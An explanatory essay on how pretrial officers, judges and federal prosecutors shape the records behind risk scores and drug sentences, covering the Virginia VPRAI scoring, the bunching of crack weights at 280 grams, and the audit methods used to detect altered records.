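After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Release may come with conditions, such as a cash bond, a curfew or electronic monitoring. Nearly five million jailed defendants go through these hearings each year, and most last two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024). In many courts the judge also sees a risk score, which uses data on earlier defendants to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Eleven states use such scores statewide, and 228 counties in other states use them too.

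A pretrial officer usually prepares the risk score. Virginia's officers work for 35 local agencies, which completed 42,270 investigations in fiscal year 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025).

### From eight answers to a recommendation

Most of Virginia's agencies still use the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, or VPRAI. The officer answers eight questions using the official manual, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (2021). Six questions cover charges, convictions, missed court dates and supervision, and the officer can look up the answers. The other two, on employment and drug abuse, depend heavily on an interview. One local agency, OAR-JACC, says it interviews defendants in jail the morning after arrest and checks their community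 ties with references (*Pretrial Services*).

Software adds up the points and converts the total into a risk level from 1 to 6. A decision table called the Praxis then combines the level with the most serious current charge and recommends release or detention. It recommends detention from level 3 upwards for a violent felony or any firearm charge, from level 5 for a violent misdemeanour, and only at level 6 for other charges. The judge does not have to follow the recommendation.

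Suppose police arrest a man for illegally carrying a concealed gun. He has a shoplifting case pending and one old conviction, and he does odd jobs for about 25 hours a week. One pretrial officer counts the odd jobs as employment and another does not.

| Question | Points for "yes" | Odd jobs count | Odd jobs do not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under active supervision, such as probation, when arrested | 2 | 0 | 0 |
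| Charged with felony drug, theft or fraud offence | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier conviction | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two or more failures to appear in court | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two or more violent convictions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unemployed when arrested | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| History of drug abuse | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **14** | **4** | **5** |
| Risk level | | 2 | 3 |
| Recommendation | | Release, with weekly meetings | Detain |

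The employment answer rarely changes the recommendation between release and detention. It can do so only if the other answers add up to exactly 4 for a violent felony or firearm charge, 8 for a violent misdemeanour, or 10 for any other charge. A history of drug abuse adds two points, so it can change the recommendation at two totals in each charge category instead of one.

### Different definitions in the same office

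Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied how officers arrive at these answers. She interviewed 74 people, 26 of them pretrial supervisors and data analysts in 11 states. The other 48 were in Virginia, where she reached staff from 22 of the 35 agencies. Most of the Virginia interviewees were pretrial officers or supervisors, and the rest included 16 public defenders and a judge. She also shadowed officers and watched bail hearings in eight jurisdictions.

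One Virginia officer said a job counted if it occupied the defendant for 20 hours a week, whether or not the person paid tax on the income. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and said odd jobs did not count. A defendant with a gun charge could therefore get opposite recommendations from the two officers.

The manual sets the minimum at 20 hours of regular, consistent work. If the man's odd jobs were steady, the colleague's answer would be wrong, though the colleague apparently believed it was right. If his hours varied from week to week, the correct answer would be less clear. Full-time students, retired people and those who care for a child or disabled relative at home also avoid the extra point.

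Drug history is harder to define. One officer looked for counselling, drug convictions or positive tests. Another, in a different jurisdiction, relied on conversation and warned that "a while" might mean two or three years to an officer and three days to someone with an addiction. The guidance Riley quotes listed drug-related convictions and past treatment as possible signs of abuse. The 2021 manual is stricter in some ways, because it requires more than one drug conviction and excludes marijuana, but it still lists past treatment without saying how far back an officer should look.

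These officers may not have wanted any particular outcome. But a loose definition also helps an officer who does want one, because the officer can defend more than one answer.

### Trying another answer

One officer described doing this on purpose when a defendant was on the border between two recommendations. The officer would go back to the employment and drug answers and "play with it and change it to see where it falls". Usually the result stayed the same, as expected from the points table. When it did change, the officer said, "I will give it to them if I think it is legitimate", and sometimes decided against it.

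Under the manual, the officer should establish the facts, enter them and then see the recommendation. This officer saw how each answer would affect the recommendation before deciding which to keep. The chosen answer may still be true, and rechecking a doubtful one could correct a mistake. However, the officer rechecked answers only when the score was close to a threshold, so defendants with equally doubtful answers but scores further from a threshold did not get a second look.

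State guidance limits later changes to the answers. The department's *VPRAI/Praxis Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) tells officers to score the defendant's circumstances at the time of arrest and not to update the answers when those circumstances change. An officer may correct facts that were wrong at the time, and may fix obvious errors or omissions when supervision begins. These rules would not stop an officer from trying out different answers before submitting the first report, and the finished report would not show this unless the software kept every earlier answer.

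A defendant could spot a wrong answer about their job in the pretrial report. But in Virginia, judges and prosecutors can see the report before the hearing, while others receive it at the hearing. That leaves the defence little time to find an employer who can confirm the defendant's hours.

### Refusals that may not have happened

The VPRAI requires an interview, and pretrial officers rely on jail staff to bring the defendant to it. In one Virginia jurisdiction, officers suspected that jail staff, to save themselves work, were reporting that defendants had refused interviews they were never offered. Elsewhere, staff asked defendants whether they wanted to talk to the agency but didn't explain what the interview was for.

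An entry of "declined" can hurt the defendant. Without an interview there is no score, and the officer can enter "declined" in the software as the reason. A public defender told Riley that courts held a note about lack of cooperation against clients, although it didn't indicate whether they would return for trial. If the suspicion is right, the pretrial officer is recording someone else's false statement in good faith.

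Riley did not observe a false refusal, and the pretrial officers had no one monitoring the conversations in the jail. A pretrial manager raised staff conduct with the sheriff but concluded that little would change, partly because the sheriff's office was far from the jail. An agency could check for false refusals by asking a sample of the defendants recorded as refusing whether anyone had offered them an interview. It could also compare refusal rates between shifts, since defendants' willingness to talk should not depend much on who is on duty.

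### Comments that do not count as overrides

An officer who disagrees with the Praxis can override its recommendation without changing the answers. The software prompts for a reason, and state guidance calls for a supervisor's approval. Each agency must follow at least 85% of the Praxis recommendations.

The officers Riley met overrode risk scores for several reasons. One recommended detention for homeless heroin users because she feared they would die if released, a danger the score is not designed to measure. Another recommended against bond for people charged with child sex offences because of the "optics". One officer preferred to recommend detention for a defendant charged with rape and "let the judge override me", for fear of being blamed if the defendant attacked someone after release. Other staff thought that a tool works best when people apply it as designed, so officers should never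 override it.

Officers can also write about "mitigating" or "aggravating" considerations without recording an override, which Riley identifies as a way around the 15% limit. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 recommendations a year and has already overridden 150. In the next case, an officer who wants detention can leave "release" in the recommendation box and write a paragraph about the defendant's heroin use. The judge may well order detention because of that paragraph, but the state's figures will show that the officer agreed with the Praxis.

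The manual invites such comments. One of its examples is a comment that a defendant's criminal history is 20 years old, which the judge might reasonably want to know. So the comments are not improper in themselves, but they make the 85% agreement rate a poor measure of how often officers really agree.

### Four ways to describe an intervention

Riley calls all these behaviours, including changing answers, "overrides" and describes them along four dimensions. Formality is how far rules or conventions govern the behaviour. Traceability is whether it leaves a record and whether that record identifies the officer. Observability is who can see it, such as a judge or the public. Enforceability is whether it breaks an explicit rule.

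The table applies these dimensions to three of the behaviours in Virginia.

| | Recorded override | Written comment | Answer changed to alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Has its own procedure | Has a box on the form | No procedure |
| Traceability | Decision and reason on record | Text on record, but not counted as disagreement | Final answer on record, but not why the officer chose it |
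| Observability | Supervisor and court | Court | Usually only the officer |
| Enforceability | Allowed within the agency's limit | Allowed | Breaks the scoring rules if the answer is false, but hard to prove if the definition is loose |

A limit on overrides therefore restricts behaviour that supervisors can already see. An officer who has run out of overrides, or does not want to explain one, can still influence the judge in two less visible ways.

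Riley's interviews are good evidence that these practices exist, but they do not show how often officers change answers or whether the changes mostly help or hurt defendants. The officer who tried different answers seemed to be looking for a reason to recommend release, but other officers leaned towards detention. Riley did not compare the recorded answers with employers' or treatment records, so she could not count the false ones. Some officers may also have kept quiet about what they did. Most of the agencies outside Virginia had grants to reduce jail populations, so their staff may not be typical.

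Researchers could use the points system to estimate the missing numbers, much like the search for bunching in birth weights. They could take defendants with firearm charges and compare the share recorded as unemployed at each point total from the other seven answers. The share might change gradually with criminal history, but if it dropped sharply among defendants with exactly 4 other points, where being recorded as unemployed changes release to detention, officers would probably be adjusting answers to get people out. A sharp rise would suggest they were adjusting answers to keep people detained. The test would miss officers who adjusted answers equally in both directions, because the changes would cancel out.

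### What federal overrides did to accuracy

Overrides are much easier to study because the original score stays on record. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people whom federal probation officers supervised after conviction. These officers used a different tool from pretrial officers, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. It has 15 items and four risk levels, and the level determines how closely an officer supervises someone.

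Officers overrode the risk level in 10.6% of cases, and about 99% of these overrides raised it. Just under half of the overrides followed a policy that let officers move people convicted of sex offences to a higher level. Most of the others were at the officer's discretion.

The next table covers only the 27,480 people with an override. It shows the share who were rearrested within two years, grouped first by their original level and then by the level the officer chose.

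| Risk level | Rearrested, by original level | Rearrested, by level after override | People at this level originally | People at this level after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% | 12,766 | 175 |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% | 9,452 | 5,503 |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% | 5,229 | 4,801 |
| High | 18.2% | 16.9% | 33 | 17,001 |

The original levels separated people fairly well by rearrest rate, except for the 33 people at the highest level. After the overrides, people at the moderate and high levels had the same rearrest rate. Cohen and colleagues summarised the difference with the AUC, which is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who was rearrested above a random person who was not, with ties counting as half. The overrides lowered the AUC from 0.67 to 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Discretionary overrides had a smaller effect, lowering it from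 0.67 to 0.63, while overrides for sex offences lowered it from 0.66 to 0.51.

Officers often justified overrides with factors that the score already included. They cited drug and alcohol problems most often, in a quarter of the discretionary overrides with a coded reason. Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting, because the same fact raises the score and then the officer uses it to raise the risk level again.

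Closer supervision could also explain the lower accuracy. If an officer correctly judges that someone is dangerous and supervises them more closely, the supervision may prevent a new offence, and the override will then look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of levels. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because both sets cover the same people and so must have the same overall rate.

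Assamidanov and Powell's *Striking a Balance* (2023) gives this explanation some support. They studied parolees in Georgia whose scores were near the border between two supervision levels, and used the random assignment of parole officers to estimate the effect of overrides. Raising the supervision level reduced rearrests, while lowering it had no significant effect. Powell works for the state department that supervises the parolees, and the estimate depends on officers having in fact been assigned at random.

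The federal data on sex offences still suggest that overrides lost information. Officers moved 93% of the people with these overrides to the highest supervision level, but rearrest rates rose with the original scores, from 6.5% for people scored low to 16.2% for low/moderate and 25.0% for moderate. Closer supervision may have lowered all three rates, but putting nearly everyone at the same level hid the differences between the groups.

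Even so, Cohen and colleagues do not recommend banning overrides. They warn that officers might then manipulate the scores to get the level they wanted. This would make the tool harder to check than overrides do, because the original score would be lost and the officer would appear to have agreed with the tool.

### How judges use the number

Judges also depart from risk scores, but they do so in front of other people. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in 2022 and 2023, or 44% of those assigned to pretrial hearings in four large urban courts, and observed one of the courts for about 50 hours.

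The judges relied on scores when it suited them. One said he sometimes cited the score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. Another dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because it reflected a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a defendant with a low score who had used a high-capacity gun magazine.

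Judges feared news coverage if someone they released then hurt somebody, but they faced no comparable political pressure when they detained a person with a low score. Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores when doing so was politically useful and otherwise ignored them. The study relies mostly on judges' own explanations, which may make their decisions seem more orderly than they were.

If a judge ignores a risk score, the score stays in the record and the defence can object. But when an officer tries two answers before settling on one, a judge who follows the resulting score has no way of knowing. This matters most when the judge is rushed. One judge told Esthappan that if he had no time to read the file, he would go straight to the section with the score.

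### Filling in the form after the decision

Child protection agencies use similar tools to assess the danger to a child. Gillingham and Humphreys observed child protection workers in Queensland, Australia, and found that some first decided what to do and then completed the tool to match. Esthappan cites earlier research on "criteria tinkering" by court officers, who adjusted a risk assessment until it agreed with their own evaluation.

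This goes further than the Virginia officer's experiments with borderline cases. If workers always choose the decision first, the tool has no influence on it, yet anyone reading the file would think the tool supported them. A manager who saw perfect agreement between scores and decisions might conclude that staff trusted the tool, when they had only learned how to fill it in to match their decisions. Prosecutors can face a similar choice when they decide what drug quantity to put on record.

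Staff may have good reasons to distrust a tool. Riley cites child welfare research suggesting that workers' overrides, unlike the federal ones, can reduce racial disparities and improve accuracy. Researchers could find this out only because the workers' decisions were recorded separately from the scores.

### Moving the scoring to a central office

Kentucky gives local officers much less control over the score. Staff in state-run call centres calculate it using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is based on age, charges and court history and needs no interview. Central staff are easier to train and supervise, and local officers cannot change the score by altering answers about drugs or employment, because the PSA does not include those questions.

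Someone still has to interpret the records. The PSA uses earlier violent convictions, for example, but states define crimes differently, so someone must decide which local offences count as violent. In another state that uses the PSA, some counties receive finished scores, while others calculate them from raw data with little guidance. A pretrial manager there complained that the state was "comparing apples to oranges". A central office can also misclassify an offence, and the mistake will affect every defendant with that conviction. But because the mistake is consistent, it is easier to find and can be corrected for everyone at once.

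Local pretrial officers can still influence judges when scoring is centralized. Kentucky's Supreme Court directs officers to prepare reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug or alcohol history. Riley notes that officers can use these reports to persuade a judge to depart from the score. In a jurisdiction without formal overrides, the head of pretrial services brought cake to the judges' meetings and had arranged for judges to receive written narratives from her supervisors.

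Local officers sometimes know important facts that a central office working from court records would miss, such as that a defendant is the only carer for a disabled parent or missed court because of a hospital stay. Riley warns that strict standardisation can also mean closer surveillance of staff and less freedom to respond to unusual cases. It is probably best to calculate the score centrally and let local officers add written comments that the judge and the defence can read and challenge. Those comments could still be biased, but officers could no longer change the score without anyone noticing.

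Virginia is moving partway towards this. Three local agencies had adopted the PSA by April 2024, and the state expects the rest to follow by the end of 2028. Under the new system, neither the PSA nor its accompanying table recommends release or detention. The table suggests conditions only after the judge has decided to release someone. In the 2025 fiscal year, the three agencies assessed nearly everyone eligible, which they had not managed with the VPRAI. The judge now gets a score even when a defendant refuses an interview or is falsely recorded as refusing one.

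Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 526* (2026), approved in April, removed pretrial officers' general duty to interview defendants. It requires officers to "conduct a risk assessment" rather than "investigate and interview". They may still hold interviews "as appropriate and when available resources permit", according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. At a Senate hearing that February, a senator who had been a pretrial officer said that interviews provide much more information, such as confirmation of a job or a medical condition (Citizen Portal's *Senate committee backs bill recognizing the Public Safety Assessment for pretrial review* (2026), an AI-generated summary).

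For the man with the gun charge, the change would end the dispute over whether odd jobs count as work. A steady job would also no longer help his score, and if nobody interviewed him, the judge might not hear about the job unless his lawyer mentioned it.

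## Drug quantities in federal sentencing

A federal drug sentence in the United States depends heavily on the recorded weight of the drugs. Congress and the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, publish fixed tables that link drug weights to prison terms, and the calculation uses these instead of a statistical model. Prosecutors and defence lawyers therefore know exactly which weights matter. In 2010 Congress raised the weights that trigger long sentences for crack cocaine, and prosecutors' records soon changed.

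### From grams to years

Congress sets mandatory minimums, the shortest sentences that a judge may normally impose. The minimum is five years for trafficking at least 28 grams of crack and ten years for at least 280 grams. Before August 2010, the thresholds were 5 and 50 grams. At the time, the same minimums applied to powder cocaine only at 100 times those amounts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Cocaine Sentencing Disparity*. Congress raised the crack thresholds to narrow that gap.

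*Mandatory Minimums and the Sentencing of Federal Drug Crimes* (Bjerk, 2017) explains how the guidelines work alongside the minimums. The judge starts with an offence level based on the type and weight of the drug, then raises or lowers it for aggravating or mitigating factors. A grid combines the final level with the defendant's criminal history to give a range in months. Since 2005, judges have been free to depart from that range, but not from the mandatory minimum.

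The table shows how one gram can affect a defendant with no criminal record. It uses the offence levels that took effect in November 2014, without adjustments.

| | 279 g of crack | 280 g of crack |
|---|---|---|
| Offence level | 28 | 30 |
| Guideline range | 78–97 months | 97–121 months |
| Mandatory minimum | 60 months | 120 months |
| Range after applying the minimum | 78–97 months | 120–121 months |

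A guilty plea usually lowers the guideline range but not the mandatory minimum. Defendants can receive a sentence below the minimum by giving prosecutors substantial help, or through the "safety valve", an exception mainly for cooperative, non-violent people with little criminal history. Bjerk found that fewer than half of the defendants whose drug weight qualified them for a minimum in 2011 and 2012 received a sentence at least that long.

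### Who establishes the weight

A federal drug sentence depends on how much the defendant trafficked, which may be far more than police or federal agents seized and a laboratory weighed. Under the sentencing guidelines, the court estimates the quantity if nobody seized any drugs or if the seized amount does not reflect the scale of the offence. Prosecutors can therefore use informants' accounts of earlier sales or count drugs that other members of a conspiracy handled (Tuttle 2025, *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*).

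A probation officer writes a report for the judge, partly from the prosecutor's file, and both sides can object to the drug weight it lists. Until 2013, a judge could impose a mandatory minimum based on that weight after finding it more likely than not to be correct. In June that year, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alleyne v. United States* that any fact that raises a mandatory minimum must be proved to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. But most defendants plead guilty, so a jury rarely considers the weight.

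Tuttle (2022), in *Online Appendix for “Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing”*, gives the example of David Tyrone Murrell, whom police arrested in March 2011 with 168 grams of crack and $6,000.50 in cash. The government first added 250 grams based on an informant's statement, but the judge rejected that evidence. The government then converted the cash into 127.58 grams of crack at about $47 a gram, for a total of 295.58 grams. At $54 a gram, the total would have been just under 280.

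### The new cluster at 280 grams

Tuttle studied 50,273 federal crack cases sentenced under the guidelines for 1999 to 2015. The cases from before 2010 provide the comparison, because 280 grams had no special meaning then. The study therefore did not need a fitted curve, unlike the study of German birth weights.

| Recorded weight | 1999–2010 | 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 g | 52.0% | 50.0% |
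| 50 g to just under 280 g | 38.6% | 35.9% |
| 280 g to just under 290 g | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| 290 g to 1,000 g | 9.0% | 10.3% |

The increase amounts to about 300 extra cases just above the new threshold. The fall in cases between 50 and 280 grams is large enough to account for about 80% of that increase, with an uncertainty range of 48% to 114%.

The evidence suggests that prosecutors mostly raised weights to reach the threshold. Bjerk had suggested that weights bunch at thresholds because prosecutors and defendants negotiate larger amounts down. If that were the main reason, the share of cases above 290 grams should have fallen, but it rose slightly. The increase at 280 grams was also twice as large in cases that went to trial without a plea agreement, though this comparison is less reliable because defendants who dispute the weight may be more likely to choose a trial.

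### Comparing charges with seizures

Recorded weights could also have changed because dealers began handling more crack or police began pursuing bigger dealers. To test these explanations, Tuttle looked for the same cluster in records that prosecutors do not control.

| Share of recorded weights from 280 g to just under 290 g | Before the change | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crack seizures that police reported to the FBI | 0.04% | 0.02% |
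| Crack that the Drug Enforcement Administration seized or bought | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| Federal prosecutors' case files | 0.4% | 8.2% |

The 8.2% figure is probably too high, because about two-thirds of the prosecutors' later files listed no weight. If all of those files are counted as outside the range, the figure still rises from 0.2% to 2.6%.

Police seizures of about 280 grams became rarer, which suggests that dealers had not started carrying that amount more often. Dealers who knew the law would also have had a reason to carry less than 280 grams, not slightly more. Surveys showed no increase in drug use or selling among Black and Hispanic people that could explain the cluster. In Florida, the share of state cocaine convictions involving large amounts barely changed, so the state does not seem to have sent more of its biggest cases to federal court.

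This is strong evidence that charging changed and offending did not. However, each seizure record covers a single seizure or purchase and is not matched to a defendant. The records would not show whether undercover agents kept buying small amounts from the same dealer until the total reached 280 grams. In that case, the investigation would have changed, but the dealer would have actually sold that amount.

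### Differences between prosecutors

Tuttle found that about 30% of prosecutors with at least ten crack cases after 2010 accounted for the cluster at 280 grams. Methods that allowed for chance gave estimates of 22% to 30%. One case at 280 grams was often enough to put a prosecutor in this group, so membership is weak evidence about any individual. The overall pattern is evidence against agents being responsible, because if they were, the cluster should not depend much on which prosecutor handled the case.

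The pattern across many prosecutors is more convincing. Those who often recorded weights just above the old 50-gram threshold were also more likely to record weights just above the new one after it rose to 280 grams. Prosecutors who did this in one district tended to keep doing it after moving to another. Their new colleagues began to do it more often and continued after the newcomers left, which suggests that they learned the technique. Judges showed no similar consistency from one threshold to the other.

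Federal prosecutors do not receive cases at random, so some may specialise in large conspiracies. That probably does not explain the bunching, because the prosecutors who bunched cases did not generally have more complex cases than their colleagues, and had about as many above 290 grams.

### Differences by race

The share of cases just above 280 grams rose by 3.4 percentage points for Black and Hispanic defendants and 1.4 points for white defendants. The white figure is based on about nine people, because the later data include only 544 white defendants. When Tuttle simulated 500 sets of cases in which race made no difference, only six produced a gap as large as the real one. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

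Black and Hispanic defendants do not seem to have trafficked larger amounts. Before 2010, recorded weights between 60 and 280 grams were distributed almost identically across the groups. The racial gap also appeared among defendants with similar education or age, though it was not statistically significant among those with the longest criminal records.

The gap was larger in states where people searched Google more often for a racial slur. Tuttle treats this as suggestive evidence of prejudice among prosecutors, but it is weak evidence about their motives because the searches measure attitudes across a whole state.

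### Why the cluster does not prove false entries

Suppose police catch a man with 150 grams of crack, and a former customer says he bought another 130 grams from him over several months. Before 2010, the 150 grams alone triggered the ten-year minimum, so the prosecutor had little reason to pursue the customer's account. The new law raised the threshold to 280 grams, which the man reaches only if the customer's 130 grams are counted.

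If the customer is telling the truth, the higher figure makes the record more complete. If he is exaggerating to get a lighter sentence for himself, the figure is misreported, even if the prosecutor believes him. The sentencing data would look the same either way. A prosecutor who could prove 500 grams might also stop at 280 because proving more takes work, and the recorded quantity would then be too low.

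Plea bargaining can also lawfully make the recorded weight differ from the true one. A prosecutor may leave out some sales in return for a guilty plea, or warn that informants will testify about more sales if the defendant goes to trial. Prosecutors sometimes use their power over charges to avoid long sentences. *Making the Crime Fit the Penalty* (Bjerk, 2005) found that prosecutors got around state "three-strikes" laws, which impose long sentences on repeat offenders, by charging some defendants with lesser crimes than those they were arrested for.

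Some of the recorded weights probably rested on weak evidence. In prosecutors' files, the share of cases just above 280 grams fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016, after the *Alleyne* ruling required stronger proof. Tuttle estimates a sharp drop at the date of the ruling, but the estimate is imprecise and is not statistically significant when limited to cases closer to that date.

In August 2013, the Attorney General also told prosecutors not to charge some non-violent defendants with quantities that trigger mandatory minimums. That instruction probably explains little of the fall, because about two-thirds of the defendants just above 280 grams had too much criminal history to benefit. The American Judges Association's *(How Much) Do Mandatory Minimums Matter* (2020) presents a study that found no evidence that the instruction changed racial disparities in sentencing.

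A drug weight that cannot meet the stricter standard may still be right. If judges accepted 100 weights that were each 70% likely to be correct, about 30 would be wrong, even if nobody had lied. To identify the errors, researchers would have to compare each recorded weight with the seizures and testimony in its case. Tuttle could not do this because the sentencing data contain no case numbers.

Accurate drug weights can still produce unfair sentences. If prosecutors look for former customers more often when the defendant is Black, white defendants with the same history could receive shorter sentences even if every recorded weight is correct.

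### Later research and the effect on sentences

*The Power of Minimum Sentencing* (Cooper, 2022), a draft paper, extended the analysis to five drugs. Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a recorded weight exactly at the ten-year threshold. More than 83% of cases at the threshold included a conspiracy charge, compared with about 45% of those somewhat below it and 47% of those somewhat above. This is consistent with prosecutors using conspiracy charges to reach the threshold. However, rounding could also explain some of the weights recorded at the thresholds for other drugs, because most of these are round numbers, such as 1 kilogram of heroin, while the threshold for crack is 280 grams.

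Cooper also studied the First Step Act of 2018, which reduced the sentences that prosecutors could expect from mandatory minimums. Federal appeals courts disagree about how much of a conspiracy's drugs to count against each member. After the Act, the racial gap narrowed only in regions where the courts' rules made it harder to count other members' drugs against a defendant. Where this was easy, bunching fell for white defendants but not for minority defendants.

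Researchers have disagreed about whether crossing the crack threshold lengthens sentences. Bjerk found no jump for crack in 2011 and 2012. Tuttle got the same result for those years, but found a jump of about two years after adding later cases. Average sentences from 2011 to 2015 were 9.6 years for 270 to 280 grams and 11.4 years for 280 to 290 grams. The guidelines probably explain the difference. In 2011 they already recommended at least 121 months for 280 grams, even for a first offence, so the ten-year minimum added little. After the Commission lowered the offence levels in 2014, the minimum had more effect.

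Crack sentences still fell overall after the 2010 law. Tuttle compares crack with other drugs and estimates that the law shortened crack sentences by about 1.3 years on average. Bjerk thinks the decline mostly continued trends that began around 2007 (*Mandatory Minimum Policy Reform and the Sentencing of Crack Cocaine Defendants*, 2016). Either way, the cases that prosecutors moved above 280 grams offset only part of the decline.

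### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Sentencing Commission amendments that took effect in November 2025 put somewhat less emphasis on drug quantity and more on the defendant's role, according to Filter's *Feds Take Small Steps Away From Life Sentences for Street-Level Drug Selling* (2025). Couriers and others whose main job was among the lowest in the drug trade should now generally get a lower offence level.

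In December 2025 the Commission asked for comments on changing how the guidelines treat methamphetamine purity (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Proposed 2026 Guideline Amendments Published December 2025*, 2025). The drug amendment that took effect in November 2026 deals with fentanyl instead. It applies the weight thresholds for fentanyl analogues, which are chemical variants of the drug, to a broader class of "fentanyl-related substances" (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Drug Offenses*, 2026). Congress had already done the same for mandatory minimums in 2025.

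The Commission cannot change the mandatory minimums. A courier may now have a lower guideline range, but a prosecutor who raises the recorded weight of crack from 270 to 280 grams can still trigger the ten-year minimum.

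## Which audits detect altered records

Tuttle could compare prosecutors' drug weights with police seizures, which prosecutors do not control. Auditors of medical or pretrial records often lack a comparable independent source, so they have to choose a method that suits the evidence they have.

| Audit | Question it answers | Detects | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart audit | Does the chart support the code? | Codes with no basis in the chart | False statements in the chart itself | A trained reviewer for every chart |
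| Threshold test | Do too many values fall just on the rewarded side? | Roughly how many entries moved | Which entries moved, and changes far from a threshold | Low if the data exist |
| Incentive switched on or off | Did records change when the reward did? | The reward's effect on records | Whether the new entries are true | Low, but someone must change the rule |
| Independent measure | Does a source outside the author's control agree? | False and missing entries | Facts that only the author observed | Low for existing laboratory results, high for new tests |
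| Blind repeat scoring | Would a second person give the same answer without seeing the first? | Answers that stretch a loose definition | Errors that both people make | A second professional's time |
| Edit log | Who wrote the entry, and when? | Late additions and deletions | False entries made on time | Cheap to collect, slow to interpret |
| Anomaly detection | Whose records look unusual? | Rare patterns | Practices that have become common | Low per record, plus audits of those flagged |
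| Causal comparison | Do similar patients get the same codes elsewhere, and do the codes predict the same outcomes? | Which reporters inflate most, or what share of codes is false | Effects of differences nobody recorded | Detailed data on many patients |

Some of these methods cannot identify a particular false entry. The threshold test showed that German hospitals had altered thousands of recorded birth weights, but not which ones. An independent measure can show whether a single entry is false, though getting one may take a lot of work. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, mentions research on public road building in which teams cut core samples from roads to compare the materials used with those reported.

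Blind repeat scoring suits answers that depend on judgement, such as whether a Virginia defendant's odd jobs count as employment. A second pretrial officer would answer the questions from a recording of the interview, without seeing the charge, the score or the first officer's answers. If the two officers disagreed equally often whatever the defendant's point total, the definition of employment would probably be too loose. If they disagreed mostly where the answer could change the recommendation, the first officer was probably adjusting answers. This audit would not detect a defendant's lies, because both officers would rely on the same interview.

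### What an edit log can prove

Nearly all electronic health record systems automatically log who opened a record, when and from where, and what they viewed or changed, according to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*.

*Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* describes a lawsuit in which such data exposed a false chart. A doctor sent home a patient who had chest pressure and shortness of breath, and the patient died the next day of a blood clot in the lungs. The data proved that the doctor added a note to the chart after the death saying the patient had declined an electrocardiogram. A reviewer who saw only the finished chart would have had no reason to doubt the note.

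Logs are less useful when someone enters a false diagnosis during the visit, because the timing looks normal. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* warns that researchers have to check their conclusions from logs against what clinicians actually did, ideally by watching them work. A doctor who left a note open for ten minutes may have been reading it or talking to the patient.

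### Looking for unusual records

Anomaly detection software searches for records or reporters that differ from the rest. *Applications of Machine Learning to the Identification of Anomalous ER Claims* (2022) uses a simple version for emergency room bills, which have five severity levels. Each claim's score is the share of claims with the same diagnosis that were billed at the same level or higher, so a low score is suspicious. If 2 of 100 claims for a sprained ankle use the top level, those two score 0.02. The data contained 1,951 diagnosis codes, and the scores are unreliable for rare ones. If a diagnosis has only four claims, for example, no score can be lower than 0.25.

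Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2022), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection*, used 11.2 million Medicare hospital claims from 2017 to rank hospitals by how suspicious their billing was. They combined three signs of overbilling: high spending on patients with similar medical histories, rare combinations of diagnosis codes, and a costlier mix of payment groups than similar hospitals had. The Department of Justice had named 21 of the 50 most suspicious hospitals in press releases about fraud. It had named about one in twenty hospitals nationally, so hospitals in the top 50 were roughly eight times as likely to have been named as hospitals picked at random.

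This result is useful for deciding where to send auditors, but it is less clear how much fraud the ranking detected. The other 29 hospitals may be innocent, or the department may have lacked the time or evidence to pursue them. Some of the 21 may have settled without admitting anything, and the press releases cover illegal payments for referrals as well as false codes.

Anomaly detection works poorly when a practice is widespread. So many of Kaiser's patients in California had a code for hardening of the aorta that software that checked only Kaiser's records would have treated the code as normal.

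### A mathematical model of gaming

Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, start from the reporter's incentives instead of looking for unusual records. In their model, an insurer chooses what share of its members to report as having a diagnosis, and picks the share that gives the highest value of:

R(d) − λ × c(d − d\*)

Here d is the reported share and d\* is the true share. R is what the insurer earns from its report. The function c is the burden of departing from the truth, such as the work of producing supporting notes and the risk of a penalty. λ (lambda) measures how strongly that burden deters this insurer, so an insurer with a low λ is more willing to misreport. Chang and colleagues assume that R and c are the same for every insurer.

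Suppose R(d) is d and c is the square of the gap between the reported and true shares. Raising d slightly then earns 1 per unit and costs 2λ(d − d\*) per unit. The insurer stops raising d when the two are equal, so it reports d\* + 1/(2λ). The table applies this to an example from the paper.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| True share with the diagnosis | 5% | 12% |
| λ | 10 | 30 |
| Reported share | 10% | 13.7% |
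| Lowest λ that fits the report | 5 | 3.7 |

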